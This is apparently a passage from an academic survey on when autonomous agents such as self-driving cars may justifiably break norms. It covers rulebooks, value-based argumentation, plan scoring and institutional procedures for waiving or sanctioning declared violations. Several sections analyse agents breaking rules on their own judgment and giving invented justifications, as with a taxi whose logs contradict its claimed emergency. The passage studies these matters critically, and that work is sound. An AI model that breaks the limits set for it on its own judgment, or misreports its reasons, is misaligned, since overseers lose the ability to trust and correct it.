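Tesla's recalled "assertive" mode, which made rolling stops at junctions, shows how a maker can build in a violation for convenience. Tesla could not argue that a car had met a situation the lawmakers overlooked, because it chose the behaviour before any particular car reached a junction, and lawmakers who require a complete stop know that junctions are sometimes empty.

The rolling-stop mode clearly fails the conditions for necessity. There was no imminent harm to prevent, and the car could easily have obeyed the law by stopping. Gert's test is less decisive. Some impartial people might allow any driver to roll slowly through an empty junction, which would make the violation weakly justifiable. But that is a reason to ask legislators to change the rule. A software setting repeats the violation in every car that uses it, whereas one impatient driver affects a few junctions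 a day.

A violation can be justified even if it was planned in advance. A carmaker could reasonably program a car to cross the centre line when this is the only safe way to avoid a serious crash, because the rule against crossing was never meant to make that danger worse. The rolling stop was also planned, but it only saved time.

### When people accept rule-breaking

Experiments on queues give some idea of which reasons ordinary people accept. For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. They wrote 25 stories about people who wanted to skip a line at a deli, an airport security check or a bathroom, and assigned each participant stories about one of the three places. At the deli, for example, one customer had dropped his soup spoon and wanted another, one was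 diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and one just wanted a sandwich.

Participants said whether skipping the line was acceptable in each story. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how it would affect the person who skipped and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Acceptance varied by degrees from story to story and did not follow a simple rule. Whether someone wanted the line's main service or something else could not explain the pattern.

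The rating about everyone doing the same correlated more strongly than any other with whether participants accepted the act. This question resembles the second step of Gert's test, although Gert asks about everyone knowing that the act is allowed. *When it's not out of line to get out of line* made the question precise with a virtual world in which agents queue for water. The researchers could then simulate what would happen if every agent left the queue and went straight to the water.

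*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a further study, which involved 403 people and added a classroom to the three locations. The researchers varied the length of the delay, how badly off the person would be if they didn't skip, and whether skipping defeated the purpose of the line. For instance, someone who finds that the apple they queued for is rotten has already waited once.

Features like these predict people's answers fairly well. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that their best model, which used the location, the reason and estimates of the effects, correctly predicted about 79% of individual answers. A standard machine-learning method did equally well. The remaining errors are probably due to disagreements between people that the recorded features do not capture.

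*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested a different explanation, that people consider what the person harmed by a violation would have agreed to. In the first study, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. Each of the 360 participants saw either one offer, between $100 and $1 million, or a threat to Hank's son, and then judged ten kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house.

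About 60% of the participants rejected every violation they saw. Overall, acceptance rose with the size of the offer and fell with the seriousness of the damage. Many participants said Hank would owe his neighbour half the money if he took it, and others said he would owe roughly enough to cover the damage.

These results could also mean that people only add up benefits and harms, so a second study let participants say that Hank should donate the money to charity. Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger he could not contact beforehand. Of the 163 participants included in the analysis, 42.3% said Hank should accept and give some of the money to Steve, 41.7% said he should refuse, and only 1.8% said he should accept and donate it. If participants had wanted only to do the most good, far more of them should have chosen charity.

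Awad and colleagues stress that such work describes people's moral judgments without establishing whether those judgments are correct. The participants also faced no real consequences. Designers can still learn from the findings that many people will object to a violation whatever the reason, and that those who accept it may still expect the agent to compensate whoever it disadvantages.

### Different values, selected cases and invented reasons

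Disagreement about values is a problem for all of these standards. Singh and Singh acknowledge that their theories and cases come from Western democracies, and that a person's own interest may be a weaker reason in a collectivist culture. They suggest that an agent could apply the relevant cultural perspective. That may work within one community, but a car that swerves into another lane affects people who never agreed to its passenger's values. Gert's answer is more helpful because people who rank harms differently can still agree that some violations are clearly acceptable and others clearly unacceptable.

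The court cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Singh and Singh see this as an advantage, because disputes with a clear outcome seldom reach court and the difficult ones show where the limits are. But the sample misses the most ordinary justified violations. Singh and Singh found no case about speeding to a hospital, for example, and suggest that police officers overlook it. Nearly all the evidence also concerns humans. A court can excuse one frightened driver without considering what would happen if a million cars running the same software did the same.

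The hardest problem is that an agent can act for one reason and give another. An employee who approves a risky loan to earn her bonus can say she was serving her client. The question of subjective validity is meant to expose this, but answering it requires evidence of what the agent intended when it acted. Estimates that software records before it acts are better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, provided that they determined the choice.

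The experiments do not show that people's stated reasons are their real ones. Awad and colleagues found that participants gave the same verdicts on skipping the line whether they rated its effects before or after judging. The researchers suggest that participants had already weighed the effects when they judged. But participants could have decided by instinct and then chosen ratings to match, and comparing the verdicts alone cannot rule this out.

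A series of violations can reveal a true motive that a single violation may never reveal. If the employee often finds good reasons to approve risky loans in the week before the bank calculates bonuses, but rarely in other weeks, her explanation for each loan becomes much less believable.

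## How an agent can decide whether to violate, and how

An agent that may have a reason to break a norm has to decide whether to break it and how. A driver whose lane is blocked can stop, cross into the opposite lane or mount the pavement. The last two options violate the rule about keeping to her lane, but they endanger different people.

Some programs decide whether and how to violate a norm by building arguments from the values at stake. Others score plans or rank the rules that a plan would break. A recent model weighs the reasons for each option against those for every alternative.

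### Arguments from values

Value-based argumentation starts from a transition system, which is a model of what can happen. It consists of states of the world, the agents, and the actions each agent can take in each state. The next state depends on the joint action, meaning what all the agents do at that moment. For example, a driver who crosses into the opposite lane may get safely past the obstacle or end up in a collision, depending on what the oncoming driver does.

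In 2007, Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon added values to these systems. For a step from state q to state q′ and a value v, a function δ gives one of three labels:

δ(q, q′, v) ∈ {+, −, =}

A step promotes a value (+), demotes it (−) or leaves it unchanged (=). The program can construct an argument for the agent's part in a step if the step promotes a value, and an argument against it if the step demotes one.

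These arguments attack one another. For example, "Cross the line, to make progress" conflicts with "Do not cross, because it is unsafe". Whether an attack succeeds depends on an ordering of the values, which researchers call an audience. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. An audience that ranks safety above progress therefore accepts the argument against crossing, and one with the opposite ranking accepts the argument for crossing. If no arguments based on the same value attack each other in a circle, each ordering yields exactly one set of acceptable arguments, which a program can compute.

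### The blocked lane

Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the method to the British rule of driving on the left, which serves both progress and safety. In their example, a stationary obstacle blocks the agent's lane and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. Both cars have room to stop. Each can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions.

In ten of them, the agent's car continues or merely slows down, and it hits the obstacle. The other fifteen have these effects:

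| Agent's car | Oncoming car continues or slows | Oncoming car stops | Oncoming car changes lane | Oncoming car mounts pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Agent loses progress | Agent loses progress | Agent loses progress | Agent loses progress; pedestrians at risk |
| Changes lane | Head-on collision; both lose progress and safety | Oncoming car loses progress | Oncoming car loses progress and safety | Pedestrians at risk |
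| Mounts pavement | Pedestrians at risk | Pedestrians at risk | Pedestrians at risk | Pedestrians at risk |

Stopping complies with the norm and keeps the agent safe, but the agent makes no progress. Since progress is one of the norm's two purposes, this is a reason to consider a violation. Changing lanes works well only if the oncoming driver stops, which the agent cannot control. If the agent ranks safety above progress, it stops, because the risk of a head-on collision outweighs the argument for changing lanes. If it ranks progress first, it changes lanes and relies on the other driver to be less reckless. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect that most people would stop.

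If there is no oncoming car, crossing no longer demotes any value, so the program cannot construct an argument against it. Stopping still demotes progress, and mounting the pavement still endangers any pedestrians there. The agent should therefore cross. The method has determined both whether to violate the rule and how. It did not need the value ordering, because crossing is at least as good as the alternatives on every value.

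The ordering of values matters when they conflict, but the labels are crude. A scraped mirror and a fatal crash both count as demoting safety, and the labels do not record how likely either is. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that an agent unsure about the other driver could calculate expected values. They still reject replacing values entirely with numerical utilities, because calculating everyone's welfare for every moral decision would be impractical.

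### Describing the choice

Whoever chooses the labels makes many of the moral judgments before the program compares any arguments. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate this with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant works all summer while the grasshopper sings. In winter the grasshopper asks for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper starves.

The same events can make the ant's refusal to feed the grasshopper easier or harder to defend, depending on which values the refusal promotes or violates. If the only values are life and pleasure, the ant has put its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life, which is hard to defend. If refusing also promotes justice, because the grasshopper knew that winter was coming, the refusal becomes more defensible. But if the ant enjoyed the singing all summer, it owes the grasshopper food in return, so justice requires the ant to hand it over.

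Bench-Capon and Modgil think that several orderings of values may be acceptable, as long as an agent does not rank its own lesser values above more important values of others. They think designers can find these orderings in court decisions and moral stories. One existing program, for example, searches for the ordering that best explains a set of past rulings. They do not recommend learning norms statistically from large numbers of cases, because this finds common patterns and justified violations are by nature unusual, so a single ruling by a high court may be more informative.

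### Scoring plans by goals and violations

A simpler approach gives every plan a number. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, a planner adds up the values of the goals that a plan achieves and subtracts the cost of each violation:

Utility(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n)

Here π is a plan, v(g) is the value of a goal g that the plan achieves, and c(n) is the penalty for a norm n that the plan violates. If a plan violates the same norm twice, the planner subtracts the penalty twice.

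The worked example is an earthquake. The agent can help to run a hospital, worth 25, and organise a camp for survivors, worth 18. A norm forbids building a shelter within three units of time after detecting shocks, with a penalty of 5. Another, with a penalty of 10, requires the agent to stop distributing water within two units of detecting poison. The planner finds three plans:

- The first achieves only the hospital and scores 25.
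- The second achieves both goals but violates the shelter norm twice, so it scores 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33.
- The third achieves both goals without a violation and scores 43.

The agent chooses the third plan, so in this example it breaks no norm. If that plan were unavailable, it would choose the second, because the camp is worth more than the two penalties. It would give up the camp only if building it took four violations, for a total penalty of 20.

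The formula's weakness is that it includes only the penalty for a violation, not the harm the norm is meant to prevent. A ban on building soon after shocks, for example, presumably protects people from a collapse. An agent that uses the formula considers only whether breaking the ban is worth the penalty, like the car owner who speeds because he can afford the fines. Designers could instead set c(n) to reflect the harm a violation does, but a single fixed value cannot reflect harm that varies from case to case.

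*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) adds a similar calculation to belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, goals it might pursue, and plans it has committed to, which it normally takes from a library. Before committing to a plan, the modified agent simulates it step by step and counts the norms the plan would fulfil and violate. It then adds a fixed amount to the plan's basic utility for each fulfilment and subtracts a fixed amount for each violation.

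In their example, floodwater threatens area 1. The agent has to isolate it, evacuate the residents to another area and send in emergency workers from a third. A norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the workers to come from area 2, 3 or 4. Simulation matters because isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the prohibition on evacuating people there begins only when the plan is under way. With every norm worth 1, and leaving out basic utility, the options score as follows:

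| Residents go to | Workers come from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty about workers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent should clearly move the residents to area 3 and bring workers from area 4. If that option were unavailable, four others would tie at zero, though two of them move residents into danger and the other two only bring workers from too far away. They tie because Meneguzzi and colleagues, for simplicity, give every violation the same weight. They note that many variations are possible. For instance, a designer can choose weights that make the agent reject every plan with a foreseeable violation,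 or limit how many violations a plan may contain.

### Rulebooks for automated driving

Even with better weights, enough small gains can add up to outweigh a grave harm. Engineers of automated cars often avoid this problem by ranking rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a ranking, which the self-driving car company nuTonomy used to specify how its cars should behave.

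Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. The measure matters most when some violation is unavoidable. If a 45 km/h speed limit scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that has to exceed it briefly has no reason to slow down again. If the score is the time spent above the limit, the car has a reason to keep the violation short. Multiplying that time by the excess speed also gives it a reason to speed less. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) measures lane violations similarly, so a car that reaches one metre into the next lane has a violation score of one metre.

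The rulebook also ranks the rules, although it may leave some pairs unranked. Let r(x) be the degree to which outcome x violates rule r. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). In words, x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the rules form a single ranking from top to bottom, the car compares outcomes on the top rule first and considers the next rule only if the outcomes tie.

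Censi and colleagues apply this to a car that is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can hit the obstacle or swerve across a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves. If an oncoming vehicle is in the way, both choices lead to a collision. For this case, they suggest ranking the avoidance of collisions for which the car is at fault above the avoidance of other collisions. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This ranking protects the company from liability, but it may not minimise injuries. A rulebook that gave top priority to limiting the energy transferred to human bodies could lead to a different choice.

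When there is time to plan, the ranking also determines how the car passes an obstacle. Suppose it can stay behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside its own lane, or leave the lane and keep a safe distance. If getting past is the most important rule, staying behind is the worst choice. The car then squeezes past if staying in the lane ranks above keeping a safe distance, and leaves the lane if the order is reversed. If the rulebook doesn't rank these two rules, neither way of passing counts as better, and the developers have to decide between them.

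A different ranking of the rules can make a car stop. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks obeying lane markings above keeping to a minimum speed. In one scenario the planner crosses a dashed line to overtake, but in another it stops the car because violating the speed rule is preferable to changing lanes. With this ranking, a car that could stop safely behind a broken-down vehicle might wait there indefinitely.

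### Recent work on rulebooks

An alternative to ranking is to list the exceptions to each rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, describes a system by Manas and Paschke with base rules and layers of exceptions. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception lets a car cross with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. A car that meets this condition does not violate the combined rule. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, argue that listing every combination of conflicting requirements in advance is cumbersome and often intractable. They also reject weighted sums, because suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios.

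Halder and colleagues therefore rank all the requirements from top to bottom. Their example has several possible paths around a broken-down vehicle. The worst path leads to a collision. Another makes the most progress but never returns to the lane. The best path passes the vehicle and then returns to the lane.

Standard methods compute ranked comparisons slowly, so Halder and colleagues turn each path's violations into a single number. The program rounds each violation to one of a limited set of levels and puts the level for the most important rule in the leading digits. In decimal, a path with violation levels 0, 3 and 7 becomes 037, and one with levels 1, 0 and 0 becomes 100. The program chooses the first path because its number is lower, however badly that path violates the less important rules.

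The original rulebooks judge complete outcomes, but a car has to choose before it knows what other drivers will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adds probabilities. The car considers how people might respond to each plan. For example, a pedestrian is more likely to cross if the car slows down. For each rule, it then calculates

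max{ρ − γ, 0}

where ρ is the plan's risk of violating the rule and γ is a tolerated level of risk. The designer may define ρ as an average, a worst case or something in between. All plans with a risk below γ count as equally good on that rule.

In the blocked lane, the tolerance can determine whether the car crosses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping carries a 0.05% chance of a collision and crossing a 0.08% chance. If avoiding collisions is the top rule and no risk is tolerable, the car has to stop, however long it then waits. With a tolerance of 0.1%, both plans score zero on collisions, so the next rule decides, and if that rule is to get past obstacles, the car crosses. If a bend hides oncoming traffic and raises the risk of crossing to 2%, crossing scores 1.9% on the top rule and the car stops. The tolerance works like the probability threshold for breaking a norm, but it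 applies to the danger of one plan, not to the agent's confidence that it has found an exception.

Researchers are now applying these ideas to controlling moving cars. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that ordinary weighted sums are a special case of rulebooks in which all rules have equal rank. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses 25 rules, each with a priority level and a condition that counts as a violation, which gives an idea of how much detail a working system needs. At the highest priority level, the car must stay more than about 62 cm from any pedestrian or cyclist. A lower-priority rule concerns "elephant racing", which means driving alongside another vehicle at a similar speed, faster than 15 metres per second.

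### Reasons that justify and reasons that require

A plan's score or rank does not show whether breaking a norm is only acceptable or required. Someone who runs into a burning house to save a stranger has a reason strong enough to justify the risk, but many people would say she was not required to go in. Slavkovik and colleagues capture this difference with a model adapted from the philosopher Tucker, who gives reasons two separate weights.

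The agent compares its options in pairs. For options A and B:

- The justifying weight JW(A‖B) is how strongly the reasons support choosing A over B.
- The requiring weight RW(A‖B) is how strongly the same reasons count against choosing B over A.

A is acceptable against B if the support for A is at least as strong as the case against A (JW(A‖B) ≥ RW(B‖A)). A is required against B if the case against B is stronger than the support for B (RW(A‖B) > JW(B‖A)).

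Slavkovik and colleagues illustrate these tests with the activists who openly post banned images about breast health. The weights for protesting and obeying are:

| Reason | Option it supports | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves public health | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Creates pressure for reform | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Takes an open, intelligible stand | Protest | 2 | 1 |
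| **Total** | **Protest** | **8** | **5** |
| Avoids a ban | Obey | 2 | 2 |
| Maintains general compliance | Obey | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **Obey** | **4** | **3** |

Protest is acceptable because its justifying weight of 8 exceeds the requiring weight of 3 against it. It is also required, because the requiring weight of 5 against obeying exceeds the justifying weight of 4 for obeying.

An activist could also post the images quietly and hope nobody notices. Secrecy lowers the chance of detection and the expected penalty, but it creates little pressure for reform. Protest passes both tests against this option too, by 6 to 4 and by 4 to 3. Under the model, the activist therefore chooses open violation over secret violation.

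A is required against B exactly when B is not acceptable against A. If both options are acceptable, neither is required, and the agent uses a third number, the commending weight, to choose the more worthwhile one. The formulas also allow both options to be unacceptable. This might suit a genuine moral dilemma, but the agent would then need another way to decide.

Small changes in the weights can change the verdict. If avoiding a ban had a justifying weight of 3 instead of 2, the total for obeying would be 5, and protest would still be acceptable but no longer required. Slavkovik and colleagues chose the weights to illustrate the method and do not explain how an agent should obtain them. The example also counts the activist's fear of a ban as a reason to obey, so a platform could make obedience acceptable by threatening a harsher penalty, without giving a better reason for its rule.

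### What designers must supply

All these methods need a great deal of information before the agent meets a difficult case.

| Method | What the agent needs beforehand | How it compares harms |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based argumentation | States, joint actions and their results; value labels; an ordering of values | By the importance of the value, not the size of the harm |
| Plan scores | Actions and their effects; values for goals; costs for violations | On a single scale, so small gains can outweigh a grave harm |
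| Rulebooks | Measures of violation; priorities; for planning under uncertainty, probabilities and tolerances | By size within a rule, and by priority between ranked rules |
| Justifying and requiring weights | Options, reasons, and two weights for each reason in each comparison | By weights that may change with the alternative |

Rulebooks seem best suited to driving, where engineers can measure distances and speeds and a regulator could publish the priorities. They are less suited to protest, because there is no obvious unit for measuring the value of taking a stand openly. The two-weight model can represent such reasons, but it may need separate weights for each pair of options. In the example, pressure for reform has a justifying weight of 3 when the alternative is obeying and 4 when it is posting secretly. Ten options would form 45 pairs and so could require 45 sets of weights.

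Value orderings are easier to state and explain, because people can understand "safety before progress" without numbers. But people still need to agree on which actions promote safety, and they cannot use the ordering to decide whether a tiny risk is worth a long delay.

### When the agent's model has the same gap

A common objection to all these methods is that the agent's model may have the same gap as the norm. Suppose a van has hit a pole and blocks the lane, and a live power cable lies across the opposite lane. The blocked-lane model includes only the obstruction, any oncoming car, whether the cars can stop, and whether there has been a collision. An agent that uses it will conclude that crossing is safe and best under every ordering of values. As with the proof about the bollards, the conclusion is correct within the model, but acting on it would be dangerous because the model omits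 the cable.

Supporters can reply that agents need not foresee every situation if they know the relevant values. A car needs no special programming for a mattress that falls off a lorry if it can recognise that something solid is in its way and that hitting it would be unsafe. Rules based on measured results have the same advantage. A rule about the energy transferred to human bodies covers every kind of collision, including those its authors did not foresee.

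This is a good reply when a new cause leads to a familiar kind of harm that the agent can predict. But valuing safety does not help an agent that cannot see the cable or does not know that cables are dangerous. The blocked lane is also weak evidence about unforeseen situations, because obstructions are common. Bench-Capon and Modgil themselves say that drivers have to cross to the other side of the road on every journey. They leave to future work how to apply a value ordering to situations unlike those it came from.

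Another reply is that the agent can revise its plan when circumstances change. The earthquake planner includes this only as an unimplemented design. Revision would help if a road became blocked halfway through a plan, but it would not by itself help with the cable, because the agent would describe the new situation with the same limited set of facts. That planner also assumes complete knowledge of the available actions, and Meneguzzi and colleagues assume that actions always succeed and have known effects.

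Adding probabilities helps only with uncertainty that the designer has represented. In Wongpiromsarn's model, the agent can allow for aggressive or inattentive drivers because these are among its scenarios. If no scenario includes a live cable, even a worst-case calculation leaves it out. Wide safety margins help a car avoid some dangers it has not identified, but they do not protect it when it drives over something it considers harmless.

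Another advantage of argumentation is that other people can supply what the agent is missing. A passenger who shouts that the cable is live is in effect offering a new argument, that crossing demotes safety. A program that accepts outside arguments could use this one even without a model of electricity. But this works only if someone knows about the danger and has time to speak, and if the agent can judge whether to believe them, since a false warning could stop it when it ought to move.

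An agent could also watch for signs that its model is incomplete, as Milli and colleagues' robot did. A car could compare its predictions with what it observes, and become more cautious if other drivers keep turning back from a lane it has classified as empty. It would then need a safe fallback, such as stopping at a blocked lane. An ambulance at the park entrance has no safe fallback, because the patient may die while it waits.

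## How an institution should answer a declared violation

When an agent breaks a norm and says so, the institution has to decide whether to accept its reason and whether to impose the sanction. It may also have to consider whether the norm needs changing. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a procedure for this. Other researchers have studied how an institution can learn from violations to improve its rules or adjust its fines.

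### From the event to the response

The procedure has eight steps:

1. The institution opens a case for every event it observes, including acts that turn out to comply. The file describes the act and its circumstances and contains the evidence, the agent's account and any argument the agent offers.
2. It works out which concrete obligations and prohibitions the agent had in those circumstances, resolving any conflicts between norms.
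3. It checks whether the act broke any of them. If not, it records the agent as compliant and closes the case.
4. If there was a breach but information is missing or inconsistent, it tries to complete the file and notes why it made each change. If the circumstances turn out to be different, it repeats steps 2 and 3.
5. It checks the agent's argument. At a minimum, the argument must be relevant to the breach, fit the agent's account and not conflict with highly reliable evidence.
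6. It decides whether to grant a waiver.
7. If it grants none, it classifies the breach as unintentional, civil disobedience, trolling or direct disobedience, testing for them in that order.
8. It responds according to the classification.

The decision in step 6 depends on four conditions. Let e be the event, Bₑ the set of obligations and prohibitions that the agent broke, and P the institution's enforcement policy. With ∧ standing for "and", the institution waives the sanction if

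Bₑ ≠ ∅ ∧ reason(e) = justification ∧ JustificationValidated(e) ∧ WaiverPermitted(P, e, Bₑ)

In words, the agent broke at least one norm and offered a justification that passed the checks in step 5, and the policy allows a waiver for this kind of breach in these circumstances.

The classification determines what happens to the agent and what the institution reviews afterwards:

| Classification | Response to the agent | What the institution may improve |
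|---|---|---|
| Norm exception | Waiver | Nothing by default; the breach stays on record |
| Unintentional | Usually a milder response | How clearly it explains its norms |
| Civil disobedience | Sanction by default | The norm |
| Trolling | Sanction | The size of its sanctions |
| Direct disobedience | Sanction | Its monitoring |

Direct disobedience covers every breach that fits no other category, so it includes very different agents: one with a sound justification that the policy does not cover, a taxi that sped to save time, and a protester who refuses to accept the penalty. The files still contain their arguments, but an official who only counted cases of direct disobedience would miss how these agents differ.

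The algorithm also gives each event a single classification. If a taxi speeds in an emergency and also has illegally worn tyres, one waiver would have to cover both breaches or neither. An institution could avoid this by opening a separate case for each breach.

### Why a waived breach stays on record

Slavkovik and colleagues separate the norms (N) from the enforcement policy (P). The norms determine what each agent must do and what counts as a breach, while the policy determines the sanction for each type of case and which arguments the institution accepts. A waiver is a decision under P that leaves N unchanged, so the institution records the case as "breached, waived" rather than "compliant".

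If a town instead wrote an exception for emergencies into its speed limit, drivers in genuine emergencies would not be breaking the limit, so the town would have no breaches to review. Separating the norms from the policy also lets the town change how it treats violations without changing what drivers must do. For example, after a series of false claims, it could start requiring a hospital record before granting a waiver and keep the limit at 50 km/h.

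### Two taxis with the same story

Slavkovik and colleagues use the example of a taxi with a sick passenger but do not work through every step. Suppose a taxi drives at 75 km/h where the limit is 50 and reports that its passenger had chest pains and that it was taking him to hospital.

The institution opens a case and finds that the speed limit applied to the taxi and that the taxi broke it. The taxi gave its reason when it declared the violation, so the file is complete. The reason is relevant to speeding and fits the taxi's account. The taxi's logs show that it changed its destination to the hospital just before it sped up, and that it slowed down again after dropping off the passenger. The policy allows waivers for medical emergencies, so the institution records the breach and waives the fine.

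A second taxi drives at the same speed and gives the same reason, but its logs show that it was empty and on its way to the airport. Its case is identical until step 5, where the logs contradict the justification. The institution therefore refuses a waiver and classifies the breach. The taxi did not offer an excuse or declare a protest, and it is not a troll in this scheme because it gave a reason. That leaves direct disobedience, so the institution imposes the fine. If the institution later discovers that the logs came from another vehicle, it must record the new classification as a change rather than overwrite the old one.

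A third taxi might give the same account but have no logs. It would pass the minimum check, because no evidence contradicts its claim. An institution that applied only this check would reward taxis for keeping poor records. It can prevent this with a policy of allowing waivers only where some evidence supports the claim.

### False claims and declared motives

Under the published design, an agent loses nothing by inventing a justification. The policy sets a sanction for each type of case, and it puts a taxi whose justification is refuted in the same type as one that admits it was in a hurry.

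A simple calculation shows how large an additional penalty for lying would have to be. Let F be the ordinary fine, q the probability that the institution exposes a false claim, and X the additional penalty. A speeder who admits having no good reason pays F. One who lies expects to pay q(F + X). Lying stops being profitable when

X ≥ F(1 − q)/q

If the fine is €100 and the institution exposes one false claim in five, the additional penalty must be at least €400. If it exposes half of them, €100 is enough. Better checking is preferable to heavier penalties, because a heavy penalty also threatens honest agents whose logs are wrong, and some of them would stop declaring their violations.

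The classification in step 7 relies even more on what agents say about themselves. An agent counts as a civil disobedient only if it publicly declares the breach, explains why the norm should change and signals that it accepts the sanction; being seen breaking the norm is not enough. But a speeder who has been caught can make the same statements, and a troll can avoid being classified as a troll by giving any reason at all.

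Confusing protesters, trolls and direct offenders has limited effects, since all three receive sanctions by default. Someone who falsely claims to be protesting gains only a place in the record that reviewers consult when considering reforms, but a false justification can get the fine removed. An institution with limited time should therefore spend most of it checking justifications.

### Appeals

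Slavkovik and colleagues did not test their design. They argue that a toy system in a narrow domain would have revealed no more about its weaknesses than conceptual analysis. Although a toy system would reveal little about how real agents lie, even a small simulation with unreliable evidence could have measured how often the checks reject true justifications and accept false ones. Ye and Steinhardt found a problem of this kind by simulating false reports.

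They also acknowledge that the design implicitly treats the institution as infallible. They note that in practice agents have a right to contest which norms applied and which sanctions followed, but leave the appeal process to future work. The institution can reclassify a case when new evidence appears, but the agent has no way to make it do so.

The case file would be a good basis for an appeal. A taxi could argue that the limit did not apply on that road, that the camera misread its speed, or that the institution wrongly rejected its justification. Each objection concerns a different step of the decision, so the reviewer would know which one to examine. The reviewer would also need evidence from another source, because a faulty log may have caused the original mistake.

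Appeals correct undeserved fines but not undeserved waivers, because a taxi that receives a waiver has no reason to appeal. To find those, the institution would have to re-examine some of the waivers it has granted, preferably chosen at random.

An agent may also argue its case before it acts. In the vaccination centre that Kampik and colleagues describe, a patient's software assistant can negotiate an exception to the eligibility rules before or after a violation. The agent in charge of the rules may grant the request, refuse it or change the rule. A physician who gives a relative a dose that is about to expire may have no time to negotiate, and has to prepare a defence to give afterwards.

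### How one car search became a rule

If the same justification keeps succeeding, the institution can write it into the rules. *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2019) gives the example of a driver who mounts the pavement to avoid an accident. If this is rare, each driver has to justify it from first principles, but if it is common, the law can recognise an exception or create a separate norm so that nobody has to repeat the reasoning.

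Their main example comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant, and to get one they must show good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), officers enforcing Prohibition searched a car for alcohol without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the search was reasonable because the car could have left the area before they obtained a warrant. The search was an exception in the sense that the warrant requirement did not apply to it, so the officers violated nothing.

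Bench-Capon's *Relating Values in a Series of Supreme Court Decisions* shows that later courts kept the exception even when the original reason for it was absent. In *Chambers v. Maroney* (1970), the court allowed the search although there was no urgency, since the car was already at the police station and its occupants were under arrest. By 1976 the court had settled on an additional reason, that people expect less privacy in a car than at home because police routinely stop and inspect cars. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Drives Home Its Concern for Privacy in Collins v. Virginia* notes that this reason extends the exception to cars that cannot immediately be moved.

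Police officers also adapted to the exception. In two cases in the late 1970s, officers who suspected that luggage contained drugs waited until someone had put it in a car. Bench-Capon presumes that they hoped to benefit from the exception. The court ruled that they needed a warrant for the luggage, but it abandoned this rule in *California v. Acevedo* (1991), partly because the rule had confused both courts and police. According to SCOTUSblog's *Collins v. Virginia*, the court held by eight votes to one in 2018 that the exception does not let police without a warrant enter a home or its immediate surroundings to search a vehicle there.

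This history suggests that when an institution turns waivers into a rule, it should record why it created the exception and check whether later cases share that reason. For example, a town that lets taxis speed to hospital because its ambulances are slow should reconsider when the ambulances improve. The institution should also expect some agents to arrange their affairs to qualify for the exception.

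### Protest and other requests for reform

Protesters provide a different kind of information, because they argue that the norm is wrong even in ordinary cases. Under Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure, a platform that bans images of breastfeeding would still ban the activists who post them, but it would record their argument for whoever reviews its rules.

The procedure does not specify who reviews these records or what should persuade them. The number of protests is a poor guide, because an organised campaign can produce thousands, while a rule that badly harms a small group may produce very few. In the paper's example, the pressure on the platform comes from advertisers, who may leave once enough users expect it to readmit the activists. A platform in this position might change its rule to protect its revenue, whether or not the activists' argument was good.

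Agents can also request a reform without breaking the norm, and Kampik and colleagues describe two ways to do so. An agent can tell the regulator that it wants to take a certain action in a certain situation without being sanctioned. It does not need to know how to write a norm to do this. A more capable agent can propose the new norm itself. The regulator, or a vote among the participants, then decides. Agents that make a request avoid the penalty that protesters receive, but a regulator may find a request easier to ignore than a protest.

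### Changing the norm or changing the fine

Once an institution has decided that a norm works badly, it can change the norm's requirement or only its sanction. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of change to the requirement. A relaxation makes fewer sequences of events count as violations, and a strengthening makes more count. An alteration does neither, as when a rule for a narrow road starts giving priority to cars from the other end.

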